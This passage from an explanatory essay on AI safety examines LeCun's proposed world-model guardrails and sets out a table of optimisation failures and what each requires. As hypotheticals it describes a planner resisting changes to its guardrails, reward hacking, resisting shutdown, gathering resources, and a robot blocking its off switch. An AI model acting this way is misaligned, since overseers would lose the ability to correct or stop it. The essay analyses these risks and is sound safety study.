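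A subtler problem arises with the world models LeCun favours, which predict an abstract summary of the future and can leave out irrelevant or unpredictable details. The details omitted in training depend on how well they can be predicted, regardless of whether they matter for safety. A guardrail computed from the summary cannot protect a vase that the summary omits.

Making guardrails immutable would stop the planner from rewriting them, but if the designers can't change them either, any mistakes in them become permanent. If the designers can change them, the planner may have a reason to prevent changes that would make its task harder.

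How much these problems matter depends on what the system is used for. Engineers can write a guardrail for a jet engine as a limit on temperature or pressure, but nobody can yet write "don't harm anyone" as a similar limit for a general-purpose assistant. LeCun's design would make a good rule harder for a system to violate, but Byrnes is right that the design doesn't supply the rule.

### Which failures need a maximiser

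Many of the failures of explicit planners can also arise from any process that selects whatever scores well, such as training, best-of-*n* sampling or a developer choosing between versions of a product.

| Failure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sacrificing things that the score leaves out | Selection on the score |
| Overestimating the chosen option | Selection on noisy estimates |
| Hacks that training has rewarded | Selection on the score during training |
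| Exploiting errors in a world model | A search or training process that uses the model's predictions |
| Hacks that training never rewarded | Usually, a system that predicts what the hack will achieve |
| Resisting shutdown or gathering resources as a means to an end | Foresight, and a goal that these actions serve |
| Giving in to tiny chances of enormous gains | Weighing utilities by probabilities, with no low limit on utility |

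Only the last of these depends on something close to the full expected-utility formula. An agent can resist shutdown without being consistent about everything else. The robot with circular preferences over its tools would still block its off switch if it cared enough about having a clean floor and predicted that being switched off would leave the floor dirty.
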